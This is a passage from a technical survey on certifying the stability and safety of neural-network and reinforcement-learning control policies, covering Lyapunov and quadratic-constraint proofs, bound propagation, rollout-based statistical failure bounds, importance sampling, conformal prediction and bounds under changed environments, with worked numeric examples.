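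The guarantee also depends on b, and power iteration can underestimate the norm used to calculate it, which makes b too large. A norm estimate of 4 gives b = 0.25, which is larger than 0.2172 and suggests that the controller will work on the second turbine. If the true norm is 5, b is only 0.20 and the guarantee doesn't apply. A search that misses the worst frequency makes the plants look more similar than they are, which can also make the controller seem safer than it is.

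The method currently handles only linear plants with one input and one output, and its analysis assumes no noise. The experiments drive each plant without its controller, so they don't suit a plant that is unstable on its own, such as a pole that has to be balanced.

### Margins of a neural policy

The gain-based results apply to linear loops. With a smooth neural policy, they describe small motions around one operating point but can be completely wrong about larger ones.

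Suppose a network had learned the policy uₖ = −xₖ − xₖ³ for the cart. The nominal closed loop is then xₖ₊₁ = −xₖ³. A cart that starts at 0.5 metres moves to −0.125 and then almost reaches the target, but one that starts at 1.1 metres moves to −1.33, 2.36 and −13.1. The loop is unstable from that start even with a perfect motor. A test with small signals would not detect this, because the cubic term is tiny close to the target, and would give a norm of about 1 and a tolerance of about 100%.

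A tester can check whether the signals are small enough by doubling the input. If the response doesn't roughly double, the linear results don't apply at that size. The signal must also be large enough to stand out from the noise. Random actions add noise, so a policy trained with PPO should use its mean action during the test. The tester also needs to repeat the measurement at other operating points, because a drone has different dynamics when it hovers than when it flies fast, and the network may respond differently too.

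Larger signals don't solve the problem, because time reversal gives the adjoint only for a linear loop. The small-gain theorem also holds for nonlinear loops, but γ must then be an upper bound on the amplification of every possible input. Experiments can't establish such a bound without further assumptions, though a certificate computed from the plant's equations sometimes can.

Scaling and delaying the actions also works when the loop is nonlinear. Turchetta and colleagues point out that their definitions work for any task with a clear success or failure. A tester could therefore weaken a walking robot's actions until it falls, but the result would apply only to the starting states and conditions tested.

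## Worst-case certificates from a model of the plant

A proof based on the plant's equations can cover every case in the uncertainty set, even for a neural policy. The checker needs only the equations and the finished network, regardless of which algorithm trained it.

### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

Most of these proofs use a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V(x) to every state x. V is zero at the operating point and positive everywhere else, and in some region around that point it falls with every step of the closed loop. If V keeps falling, the state converges to the operating point. For a pendulum with friction, V can be the energy, which falls until the pendulum hangs still.

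The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to the operating point. It is often limited. For example, a motor may be able to catch a pole that leans slightly but not one that is nearly horizontal. Computing the whole region is rarely possible, but a Lyapunov function V can identify part of it. If V falls at every state with V(x) ≤ 1, other than the operating point, the state can't leave this set and the loop converges from anywhere inside it. A common choice is V(x) = xᵀPx with a positive definite matrix P, which makes the set an ellipsoid. For an uncertain plant, V has to fall for every plant in the uncertainty set.

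The same ellipsoid also proves safety if it contains no forbidden state, such as one in which the pole leans more than 12°. (Barrier functions, a related kind of certificate, prove safety without requiring the loop to converge.)

### Quadratic constraints

*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* finds such an ellipsoid for a neural policy. Most operations in a network are linear, because they multiply by weights and add constants. The activation functions, such as tanh, are the nonlinear part. The method replaces each of them with an inequality:

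1. Separate the activation functions from the rest of the network. Call the input of neuron i yᵢ and its output zᵢ.
2. Choose a limit on the inputs to the first layer, and calculate how large the inputs to the later layers can then become.
3. Bound each activation function by a local sector, the area between two straight lines. For inputs between −ȳ and ȳ, tanh lies between lines with slopes a = tanh(ȳ)/ȳ and 1, so (zᵢ − aᵢyᵢ)(yᵢ − zᵢ) ≥ 0.
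4. Describe the plant's uncertainty by a similar inequality. If the error w in the action u is at most 10%, then 0.01u² − w² ≥ 0.
5. Search for a matrix P and non-negative numbers λᵢ and μ such that, unless x, z and w are all zero,

   V(xₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ) + Σ λᵢ(zᵢ − aᵢyᵢ)(yᵢ − zᵢ) + μ(0.01u² − w²) < 0.

6. Require the ellipsoid to lie inside the region where the first-layer inputs stay within the limit from step 2.

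The terms added to the change in V are never negative for the actual network and every plant in the uncertainty set, so V must fall. If the uncertainty has memory, as with a slow motor, its inequality holds for sums over time instead of at each step, and a similar argument works.

The condition in step 5 is a linear matrix inequality, which standard software can solve while searching for a large ellipsoid. Step 6 is necessary because the sectors are valid only for limited inputs. A tighter input limit gives narrower sectors but leaves less room for the ellipsoid. The 2020 paper suggests trying a series of limits and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid.

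### A policy with one neuron

Suppose a deviation x grows by 20% per step without control, so xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ, and the policy is a single neuron, u = −tanh(x). The control input is always below 1 in magnitude. At x = 5, the uncontrolled growth is 1 per step, so the true region of attraction extends to just under 5 on each side of zero.

Over all inputs, the tightest sector containing tanh is bounded by lines of slope 0 and 1. This sector gives no certificate because it also includes a neuron whose output is always 0. With such neurons, the policy applies no control, so the deviation grows.

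Limiting x to between −2 and 2 raises the lower slope to tanh(2)/2 = 0.482. With V(x) = p·x² and z for the neuron's output, the condition becomes

p(1.2x − z)² − p·x² + λ(z − 0.482x)(x − z) < 0.

With λ = 2p, the left side divided by p is −0.524x² + 0.564xz − z². This is negative unless x and z are both zero, because 0.564² is less than 4 × 0.524. With p = 1/4, V(x) ≤ 1 is the same as |x| ≤ 2, so the loop converges from every initial state in that range.

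Widening the range of x reduces the lower slope, but the condition has a solution as long as that slope is above 0.2. This holds up to just under 5, so the method finds the entire region of attraction. If the actuator can also be wrong by 25%, the certified region shrinks to about 3.7 on each side. This is also close to the true limit of 3.75, where the growth equals 0.75, the most that an actuator 25% too weak can push.

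Results are rarely exact for larger networks and plants. The 2020 paper certified two policies trained by policy gradient, each with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. One balances a pendulum using a motor of limited strength. The plant's equations contain the nonlinear term sin θ, which the method bounds the same way it bounds a neuron.

The other policy steers a simulated car at 28 metres per second, with up to 10% uncertainty in the steering. The paper certified it twice, first with sectors alone and then with additional inequalities, based on the slope of tanh, that link each neuron's values at consecutive steps. These inequalities improved the proof without changing the policy. The ellipsoid's volume became about 1.9 times as large, and the largest first-layer input limit for which the method found a solution rose from 0.67 to 1.4.

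### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Certificates are pessimistic partly because sectors treat neurons as independent. Suppose a network has two neurons with the same input and computes u = −2tanh(x) + tanh(x). This is the same policy as before, so its region of attraction still extends to almost 5. But each neuron now has its own sector, so the method allows the first neuron to follow the lower line while the second follows the upper one, even though their outputs are always equal. The push is then only (2a − 1)x. To overcome the growth of 0.2x, the slope a has to be above 0.6, so the certified region can't extend beyond about 1.5.

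Bound propagation uses the real functions instead. It takes a range of states, calculates the lowest and highest value that each operation can produce, and passes these limits on to the next operation. To show that x shrinks everywhere between 1 and 4, one has to prove that

2tanh(x) − tanh(x) − 0.2x > 0.

On this range, tanh(x) lies between 0.762 and 0.999, so the left side is at least 1.523 − 0.999 − 0.8 = −0.276. This bound is too loose to prove the inequality, because it combines the two neurons' outputs from different ends of the range.

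Branch and bound splits the range and computes a new bound for each piece. The lower bound is 0.04 between 1 and 2.5, and 0.17 between 2.5 and 4. Both are positive, so one split completes the proof for this range. The state can't overshoot to the other side, because the push is always smaller than x. Smaller pieces give tighter bounds, but their number can grow quickly.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) uses the program α,β-CROWN, which calculates tighter bounds than this simple version and runs on graphics processors. The paper writes an uncertain actuator's error as w = 0.25·δ·u, with δ between −1 and 1, and treats δ as another coordinate to split.

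The program then has to prove that, for every state with V(x) ≤ ρ and every δ, the next state also satisfies V ≤ ρ and has a lower V than the current one. The search tries different values of ρ to find the largest region for which the proof succeeds. The program can only prove strict inequalities, and these fail at the operating point, so Junnarkar and colleagues leave out a small region around it.

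### The pendulum with 25% input uncertainty

Junnarkar and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The motor's maximum torque is just enough to hold the pendulum horizontal. If the motor is 25% weaker than this, it can hold the pendulum still only at angles up to about 50° from upright.

The starting controller is a recurrent network with eight neurons and two memory variables. It came from a design method based on matrix inequalities, not from reinforcement learning. The table gives the certified area in terms of the pendulum's angle and angular speed.

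| Method | Certified area (rad · rad/s) | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality | 0.80 | 2 seconds |
| Bound propagation before training | 6.0 | 21 minutes |
| Bound propagation after training V only | 7.1 | 106 minutes |
| Bound propagation after training V and the controller | 8.1 | 115 minutes |

The training is called adversarial because it searches for violations of the proof's conditions and then removes them:

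1. Start with the controller and the quadratic V from the matrix-inequality design.
2. Draw random states and actuator errors from a box, and use gradient descent to find the points that violate the conditions most.
3. Adjust V, and the controller if it is included, to reduce the violations and enlarge the region.
4. When several rounds pass without a violation, simulate the loop from starting states beyond the box. Extend the box to cover the rollouts that return to upright.
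5. When the box stops growing, fix V and the controller and run α,β-CROWN.

Only the last step produces a proof. In a second experiment, with a limited external disturbance instead of an uncertain actuator, the gradient search found no violation up to an area of 13.1, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 12.5.

The first three rows of the table use the same controller, so the actual region of attraction is the same in each. The first two rows also use the same V, but their certified areas differ because the matrix inequality replaces the neurons, the motor's torque limit and the sine in the pendulum's equations with sectors, so the proof must also cover many loops that behave worse than the real one. Bound propagation uses these functions directly and keeps an inequality only for the unknown actuator error. In the experiment with the external disturbance, this change alone increased the area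 from 0.16 to 8.2.

The increase from 6.0 to 7.1 comes from changing the shape of V. An ellipsoid may fit the true region poorly, so a second network multiplies the quadratic function by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25, which bends the ellipsoid's boundary. Only the increase from 7.1 to 8.1 involves a change in the controller. This increase doesn't prove that the new controller tolerates more, because the training may only have made the controller easier to certify.

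These areas also depend on the controller's memory. A combination of angle and speed counts towards the area if some setting of the two memory variables places the whole loop inside the certified region, so the guarantee applies only if the memory starts at such a setting.

The method also works with ordinary feedforward networks and with a fixed controller, so it could check a policy trained with PPO. The 2026 experiments did not include such a policy.

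### Limits on the policy's gradients

*Stability-certified reinforcement learning* (Jin and Lavaei, 2018) uses only limits on the policy's partial derivatives, which measure how strongly each action responds to each observation, and does not analyse individual neurons. The certificate covers any policy within these limits, so it can hold even while training is still changing the network.

Suppose that, without control, a plant halves any deviation at each step, so xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + uₖ, and the policy outputs 0 at x = 0. If the policy's slope is always between −L and L, the loop is stable for any L below 0.5. This is essentially the small-gain theorem. If the slope is known to be between −L and 0, so the policy always acts against the deviation, the loop is stable for any L below 1.5.

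Jin and Lavaei used this kind of information in two simulated tasks, one with aircraft flying in formation and the other with generators in a power grid. The table gives the largest certified Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a policy's output can change relative to its input.

| Description of the policy | Aircraft | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which observations each policy uses | 1.2 | 0.6 |
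| Also the signs of the partial derivatives | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The evidence for the last row is weaker because the signs came from observations during training. The certificate is valid only if the same signs also hold in states that training did not visit.

During training, the algorithm rescaled the network's weights to keep the policies within the limits. On the power grid, policies trained without limits collected slightly more reward at first. After about 500 iterations, their performance began to deteriorate, and they eventually destabilised the grid.

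The plant must already be stable, or another controller must stabilise it first, because the limits include a policy that does nothing, under which an unstable plant would fail. The approach therefore suits a learned policy that improves on an existing controller, but not one that has to balance a pole by itself.

### Staying close to a reference controller

If engineers already trust a conventional controller, they can instead prove that the neural one behaves similarly. Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, compare the output y of the neural loop with the output ŷ of a reference loop that starts in the same state. They treat the difference as a system of its own, which starts at zero. Two things drive it away from zero: the plant's uncertainty and the network's remaining error after training.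 Quadratic constraints describe both and give a bound γ such that

‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ γ·√(‖y‖² + ‖ŷ‖²),

where ‖y‖ has the same meaning as in the small-gain theorem, here for the entire run.

For a simulated robot arm, γ was 0.057, which limits the deviation to about 12% of the reference output. In two simulations, the relative error peaked at about 0.045 and 0.051, just below the bound. A bound on energy still permits a brief, large deviation. Zenati and colleagues also derive a bound on the largest deviation at any moment, but their software could not calculate it.

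The network in this test learned to track the reference loop. A policy that maximises a reward may behave very differently from any reference, and the bound would then be large even if the policy were robust.

### Reward martingales for observation error

Random errors in the observations can also be part of a proof. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, bound the expected total reward when the policy receives noisy observations. They look for a function h that never overestimates the reward still to come. In every state s before the end of the episode, it has to satisfy

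h(s) ≤ reward of this step + expected value of h at the next state.

If h is at most zero in the final states, h(s₀) is a lower bound on the expected total reward from the starting state s₀. Reversing the inequality gives an upper bound.

For example, suppose a cart-pole earns a reward of 1 per step until the pole falls, and the noise never causes more than a 1% risk of a fall in the next step. Then h = 100 in every upright state and 0 after a fall satisfies the condition, because 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The expected total reward is therefore at least 100.

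In practice, h is a neural network. An algorithm trains it, checks the condition on a grid of states, adding a safety margin to cover the states in between, and retrains it on any states where the condition fails. Zhi and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with two or four state variables, and report that the bounds closely enclosed the simulation results. They also bound the probability of an unusually low total reward.

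These guarantees apply to reward, not to stability or safety. The method requires a known, deterministic plant, a known noise distribution, and episodes with finite expected length.

### Limits of a certificate

A certificate covers only the uncertainty included in the model. In the pendulum test, the actuator error could be at most 25% of the action at every moment. This bound covers an actuator whose strength varies during a run, but not one that responds late. A late actuator may still push after the policy has reduced its action to zero, when the bound allows no error. The sums over time in the 2020 method can represent delays, but the engineer has to include the delays in the model. The car's certificate also assumes a straight road, although the policy trained on curved ones.

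If the equations come from a model fitted to data, the uncertainty set must also cover the model's error, including error from fast processes the model omits, such as the electrical delay in the earlier motor example.

A policy may still be robust if a method fails to certify it. For the pendulum, two methods certified very different areas for the same controller. Finding a state at which V rises rules out only that V, and another function may still prove stability. To show that the loop can't tolerate a change, you need a failing case, such as a rollout that diverges.

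The computation required also grows with the size of the problem. Adding the slope inequalities in the 2020 method gives the Lyapunov function an extra variable for each neuron. For the car, P grows from 10 independent entries to more than 2,300. In bound propagation, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. The proofs after training took more than an hour and a half on a fast graphics card for the pendulum loop, which had only four state variables and one uncertain coordinate. In Jin and Lavaei's approach, the size of the matrix inequality doesn't depend on the number of neurons, but the method needs valid limits on the network's gradients and describes the policy more coarsely.

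## Bounding the violation probability from rollouts

A tester who doesn't know the plant's equations can bound the violation probability by running the trained policy many times and counting the failures. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, but it can't rule out failure.

### Rollouts without a failure

If the violation probability is p, N independent rollouts all finish without a violation with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is larger than a limit e, this probability is below (1 − e)ᴺ. A tester who sees N rollouts without a violation can therefore conclude that p is at most e, with confidence 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ. Cloete and colleagues use this bound to certify a policy before they adapt it to a new task.

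For the cart-pole, the tester needs 688 clean rollouts to show with 99.9% confidence that the violation probability is at most 1%, because 0.99⁶⁸⁸ is just under 0.001. To show with 99.9999% confidence that it is at most 0.1%, the tester needs 13,809 clean rollouts. At five seconds per rollout, the smaller test takes 57 minutes of balancing and the larger one takes 19 hours.

Most of this increase comes from the tighter limit on p. If β is the permitted chance of a wrong conclusion, N is roughly ln(1/β)/e. Raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% therefore only doubles the number of rollouts, while reducing the limit from 1% to 0.1% multiplies it by ten. A limit of one in a million would take about 6.9 million rollouts without a violation at 99.9% confidence.

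Hoeffding's inequality would give a weaker limit of 7.1% from the same 688 rollouts. It allows for any score between 0 and 1, while the formula above uses the fact that each rollout either passes or fails.

### Rollouts with failures

If k of the N rollouts fail, the limit e is the solution of

Σ C(N, i)·eⁱ·(1 − e)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β, summed over i = 0, …, k

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i rollouts out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer when the violation probability is exactly e. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − e)ᴺ.

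Two failures in 688 rollouts raise the upper limit on the violation probability from 1% to about 1.6% at 99.9% confidence. The observed failure rate is 0.3%, but a policy with a violation probability of 1.6% would fail at most twice in about one of every thousand such tests. A tester who expects up to two failures and wants a limit of 1% should plan about 1,120 rollouts from the start.

### Importance sampling for rare failures

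When failures are rare, most rollouts provide very little information. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test, then corrects for this by weighting each failure. The weight is the probability density of the rollout's conditions in normal use divided by their density in the test.

Suppose 1% of the cart-pole's starting states are risky, and the policy fails in 10% of rollouts from those states and never from the others. The violation probability is 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary rollouts contain one failure on average. If the tester instead draws half of the starting states from the risky region and half from the usual distribution, risky states appear 50.5 times as often as normal. The test produces about 50 failures, each with a weight of 1/50.5, so the estimate is again about 0.1%. The estimate's typical error falls from about 100% of the true value to about 14%.

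In a real test, the risky conditions are unknown and may be a long sequence of disturbances. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a neural network to output a distribution for the next disturbance given the current state. The algorithm simulates rollouts with the current network, favours those that come close to failure and are likely in normal use, fits the network to them, and repeats.

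The weight of a rollout is the product of the density ratios at its steps. A ratio of only 1.05 at each of 200 steps produces a weight of about 17,000, so a poor choice of disturbances can give a few rollouts almost all the weight.

Delecki and colleagues tested four simulated systems, with 50,000 rollouts per estimate and ten estimates per method. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true failure probability, which they estimated from ten million ordinary rollouts. The cross-entropy method is an older way to adapt the disturbances, and here it does so without using the current state.

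| System | Failures per 100,000 rollouts | Ordinary sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. It therefore missed about half of the failures, and its estimates were on average 54% too low. They varied little between the ten repetitions, so a tester who judged the method by its consistency would have wrongly trusted them. Ordinary sampling had a larger average error, but its estimates varied enough for a tester to suspect they were unreliable.

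These are estimates without a confidence level. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound. They draw a share α of the conditions from the suspected failure region and the rest from the normal distribution, so that no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). If Z̄ is the average over all rollouts of the weighted result, counting a success as 0, and V is the sample variance of these results, then with confidence 1 − β

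p ≤ Z̄ + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7W·ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

The normal share also protects against a missed failure mode. The test can still sample any condition that occurs in normal use, and a failure outside the suspected region receives a large weight. A wrong guess about where the failures are therefore loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

The last term of the bound stays large until N is large, however well the tester has guessed. In the example with the risky starting states, 1,000 weighted rollouts give a bound of 3.7% at 99.9% confidence, while the ordinary binomial bound with one failure in 1,000 rollouts is 0.9%. With a million rollouts, the weighted bound is 0.105%, slightly below the binomial bound of 0.110%. Importance sampling can therefore improve an estimate with far fewer rollouts than it needs to improve a guaranteed bound.

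Dietrich and colleagues report a similar gain on a simulated quadrotor with a conventional controller. With a million rollouts, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the binomial bound was 1.43%, against a true value of about 1.37%. The suspected region missed some failures, so they took only 15% of the conditions from it. For a car braking behind another car, where the region was more accurate, the weighted bound approached the true value much faster than the binomial bound did.

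### Conformal prediction for whole trajectories

Counting failures doesn't show which starting states are safe. Conformal prediction can help because it turns any model's prediction errors into an interval that contains the true value with a stated probability.

Suppose a model predicts the cart-pole's largest lean from its starting state. The tester runs 99 calibration rollouts and records how far the actual lean exceeds the prediction in each. The error of a new rollout from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with these 99 errors, so it exceeds the 90th smallest calibration error with a probability of at most 10%. If that calibration error is 3° and the model predicts a lean of 8°, the upper bound on the lean is 11°, below the limit of 12°.

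For n calibration rollouts and an error rate α, the tester sorts the calibration errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This works for any model, although a poor model gives a wide interval. The calibration and new rollouts must come from the same distribution, so a changed environment requires a correction.

Predicting a whole trajectory requires an interval at every step. One approach divides the permitted error probability among the steps. With 50 steps and a total of 10%, each step gets 0.2%, which requires at least 499 calibration rollouts. A less conservative approach scales the prediction errors so that steps that are hard to predict don't dominate, then scores each rollout by its largest scaled error over all steps.

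Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use both approaches to check policies on plants with unknown equations:

1. Train a neural network to predict the next state, and apply it repeatedly to predict a trajectory under the policy.
2. Use 1,000 calibration trajectories to put a margin around the prediction at each step, wide enough to contain the whole true trajectory with 90% probability.
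3. Draw 2,000 new starting states and find the share x for which the prediction and its margin stay clear of every unsafe state.
4. Calculate a lower bound on the probability of a safe trajectory, (x − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)))·(1 − α)·(1 − δ), with N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, this bound is only 83%, whereas 2,000 rollouts of the real loop without a violation would limit the violation probability to 0.15% at 95% confidence. Counting violations therefore gives a much stronger guarantee for a finished policy and a fixed episode length. But the conformal method can identify suspect starting states before the policy runs from them, and training can use the same margins to make the policy easier to verify.

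The formula also assumes that the margin works 90% of the time from every starting state, while conformal prediction guarantees this only on average. If only 20% of starting states pass the check, the misses could all be among them, and half of the states that passed would be unreliable. Subtracting α from the share that passes, instead of multiplying that share by 1 − α, avoids this assumption. The two methods give similar results when nearly all states pass.

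Ma and colleagues trained a cart-pole policy that they could verify for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the policies from five other safe-learning algorithms had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On two drone tasks, two of those algorithms had guarantees for similarly long periods, but only because their drones hardly moved.

### Barrier certificates fitted to rollouts

A barrier function B defines a region of states, B ≥ 0, that contains every starting state and no unsafe ones. The loop is safe if it cannot leave this region. Without the plant's equations, the tester can only fit B to recorded rollouts and bound the probability that a new rollout contradicts it.

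The failure count then needs a correction because B can overfit the sample. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) applies the known result that fitting d parameters has the same effect on the bound as d − 1 failures when the rollouts contain no violations. With three parameters, 688 clean rollouts therefore bound the violation probability at 1.6% instead of 1%, and with 30 parameters the bound is about 7%. If the fit ignores some violating rollouts, the bound also includes a factor for the number of ways to choose them.

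Prashant and Easwaran apply this to PPO policies that control a cart-pole and a four-legged robot from camera images. A second network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and B is a linear function of that list. They fit one cautious barrier and one generous barrier, then retrain the policy from starting states that led to the area between the two.

After the first round of training, the upper bounds on the violation probability were 48% for the cart-pole and 41% for the robot, from 1,000 rollouts at 99.9% confidence. After retraining, the recalculated bounds were 15% and 18%. Continuing with ordinary PPO instead gave bounds of 43% and 45%.

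These figures come from a simplified formula that can underestimate the limit. With one parameter and no violations, it gives a limit of 0 regardless of the number of rollouts. The improvement between rounds is probably real, but a safety claim should use the full sum.

### Stability from a finite number of rollouts

Stability depends on what happens after the last recorded step, so no number of clean rollouts proves it directly. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, replace the usual Lyapunov condition, which must hold at every state, with an average over M rollouts of T steps. They require the average of

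L(xₖ₊₁) − L(xₖ) + a·c(xₖ)

to be below zero by some margin. Here L is the Lyapunov function, a is a positive constant, and c is the squared distance from the operating point, capped at a maximum c̄.

Two corrections link this average to long-term stability. The error from having only M rollouts shrinks as M grows, by Hoeffding's inequality. The error from stopping after T steps is at most 2(α₂ + a)·c̄·Tᵞ⁻¹, where α₂ is a constant with L ≤ α₂·c. The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how quickly the distribution of states settles. Its value for the loop has to be assumed, because rollouts of limited length can't show how the distribution behaves later.

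Han and colleagues state that the probability of stability approaches 1 as M and T grow. However, the correction for rollout length is too large for a practical test. The changes in L over a rollout add up to L at the end minus L at the start, so the average decrease per step is at most α₂·c̄/T. The correction is more than twice that for rollouts of any length, so no recorded decrease can outweigh it.

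The paper also derives a training algorithm from the averaged condition. In a simulated cart-pole task, the algorithm stabilised the pole better than the standard method it extends. This is evidence that the condition is useful for training, but it doesn't certify the resulting policy.

### Guarantees over unseen environments

A claim about most environments has two sources of uncertainty, because the tester sees only some of the environments and only some rollouts in each.

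Suppose the tester draws 95 poles at random and runs the cart-pole 300 times with each, without a failure. If more than 5% of all poles had a violation probability above 1%, a randomly drawn pole would pass all 300 runs with probability at most 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.952, and all 95 poles would pass with probability below 1%. So the tester can say with 99% confidence that at least 95% of poles have a violation probability of at most 1%.

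Schnitzer and colleagues handle the more general case in which the policy sometimes fails in every environment. They use separate environments for training and verification. In each verification environment, they use rollouts to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and put an interval around each estimate. The worst case within these intervals gives a lower bound on the policy's performance in that environment, and the bound is correct with 99.99% probability. The lowest of these bounds becomes the guaranteed performance level.

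If the performances in 300 verification environments were known exactly, the zero-failure bound would give 99% confidence that at most 1.5% of new environments fall below the lowest performance. But the performances are estimates, and the probability that all 300 limits are correct is only 97%. The method therefore allows a few limits to be wrong and counts those environments as failures, which raises the bound to 2.7%.

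In the drone example, the guaranteed probability of reaching the target without a collision was 0.71, and at most 2.7% of new environments should fall below it. Of 1,000 new environments tested, 0.3% did. The lowest true performance in the sampled environments was 0.711, so estimating performance from up to a million rollouts per environment lowered the guarantee only slightly. A user can guarantee a higher performance by ignoring the five or ten worst environments, but this raises the 2.7% bound to 5.2% or 7.5%.

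The risk calculation depends only on the number of verification environments, not on the size of the plant or policy. Estimating the intervals is harder because the method needs a finite list of states, and the experiments had at most about 81,000. When the plant is continuous, other statistical tests can replace the intervals if they give a lower limit with a known confidence.

### Common misuses

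Testing many policies and keeping the best one invalidates the bound. At 95% confidence, 99 clean rollouts limit the violation probability to 3%. Suppose a developer has 50 policies, each with a true violation probability of 4%. Each has a 1.8% chance of passing 99 rollouts, but the chance that at least one of them passes is 59%. The bound remains valid if the developer chooses a policy on one set of rollouts and tests it on a fresh set. The developer can also divide the permitted 5% error among all 50 policies, which raises the requirement to 227 clean rollouts each.

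Restarting the count after a failure has the same effect. A policy that fails 4% of the time will produce 99 clean rollouts in a row after about 1,400 rollouts on average. The tester has to fix the number of rollouts in advance and count every failure.

The rollouts must also be independent. Suppose a tester reaches 688 rollouts by running each of 43 poles 16 times, and 1% of poles from the factory always fail. There is a 65% chance that all 43 poles are good, in which case all 688 rollouts succeed. For a claim about all poles, this test contains 43 independent results, which support a limit of 15% rather than 1% at 99.9% confidence. Rollouts that share a battery, a calibration or a random seed cause similar problems.

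Retraining after the test creates a new policy, and the old bound no longer applies. Cloete and colleagues show how to keep a weaker bound if the change is very small. If no action becomes more than α times as likely in any state, the limit on the violation probability grows by at most a factor of αᵀ over T steps. For a 250-step cart-pole episode, α = 1.01 raises a 1% limit to 12%, and α = 1.02 raises it above 100%, which makes the bound useless. After most retraining, it is easier to run the test again. The new test needs fresh rollouts, especially if the developer used the old failures to improve the policy.

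Finally, a result for one distribution of environments is not a worst case, though people sometimes read it as one. The drone's 2.7% bound applies to new days with weather from the same distribution as the test days, not to a windier season. Even in the tested weather, the drone could crash on every flight on up to 2.7% of days.

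## Carrying a bound over to a changed environment

A bound on the violation probability applies only to the environment that produced the rollouts. If the plant changes afterwards, the old rollouts can still be useful, because a plant that behaves almost as before should fail about as often. To bound the violation probability of the changed plant, the tester needs to measure the change and know how much a change of that size can add to the probability.

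In the examples below, the old limit on the violation probability is e = 1%, and an episode has T = 250 steps, as for the cart-pole.

### The product bound

The probability of a particular rollout is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at every step, by the probability of the action and the probability of the next state. Suppose that with the new plant, no next state is more than α times as likely as before, whatever the current state and action. Each of the T next-state factors then grows by at most α, so no rollout becomes more than αᵀ times as likely. Adding up all the rollouts that break the requirement gives

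new violation probability ≤ e·αᵀ.

Cloete and colleagues prove a general version in which the policy, the dynamics and the starting states can all change at once. A change in the starting states adds one more factor. The new limit holds with the same confidence as the old one, provided the change stays within α.

As with a retrained policy, α = 1.01 raises the limit from 1% to 12%. The bound is vacuous above about α = 1.0186, where the limit reaches 100% because 1.0186²⁵⁰ is about 100.

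The product bound is usually much too high. Probabilities add up to 1, so if some next states become more likely, others become less likely. The bound includes only the increases. Suppose random knocks hit the pole in 1% of steps, and the pole falls only if knocks hit it in two consecutive steps. It then falls in 2.4% of rollouts. If knocks become 10% more frequent, this rises to 2.9%, a factor of 1.2. The product bound applies α = 1.1 to all 250 steps, although most of them contain no knock, so it allows a factor of 22 billion.

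For some simple changes, no finite α exists. Suppose the next state is a predicted value plus Gaussian noise, and a light wind shifts the mean of the noise by δ standard deviations. For a noise value z standard deviations above the old mean, the new probability density divided by the old one is

exp(δz − δ²/2).

This ratio grows without limit as z increases, however small δ is. With δ = 0.01, it exceeds 1.0186 in about 3% of steps. In a simulator without noise, any change in the next state makes the ratio infinite, because the new next state previously had zero probability.

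The ratio stays finite if the new noise also has a smaller spread. For a shift m in the mean and a standard deviation that falls from σ₁ to σ₂, Cloete and colleagues derive

α = (σ₁/σ₂)·exp(m² / (2(σ₁² − σ₂²))).

If the mean shifts by 0.01 standard deviations and the noise becomes 0.5% smaller, α is 1.01 and the new limit is 12%. If the mean shifts by the same amount but the noise doesn't change, the formula gives no limit. Cloete and colleagues use the formula for policies, where a designer can reduce the randomness of the actions, but an engineer usually can't reduce the noise in a plant.

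### Predicted and observed violations

Cloete and colleagues tested the product bound in simulation by changing the policy but not the plant. A robot had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. From about 10,000 rollouts, they bounded the violation probability of a cautious base policy at 0.9%. They then introduced a policy meant to reach the goal faster. At each step, their method, SPoRt, replaces this policy's action distribution with the closest distribution that makes no action more than α times as likely as under the base policy.

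They tested this on two kinds of fast policy, one trained without regard to the hazard and the other trained under SPoRt's restriction. For each α, they ran 1,000 new episodes and calculated a second bound from the failures.

| α | Limit from the product bound | Limit from 1,000 new episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | About 2.5% |
| 1.12 | 10% | About 2.5% |
| 1.25 | 100% | About 2.5% |
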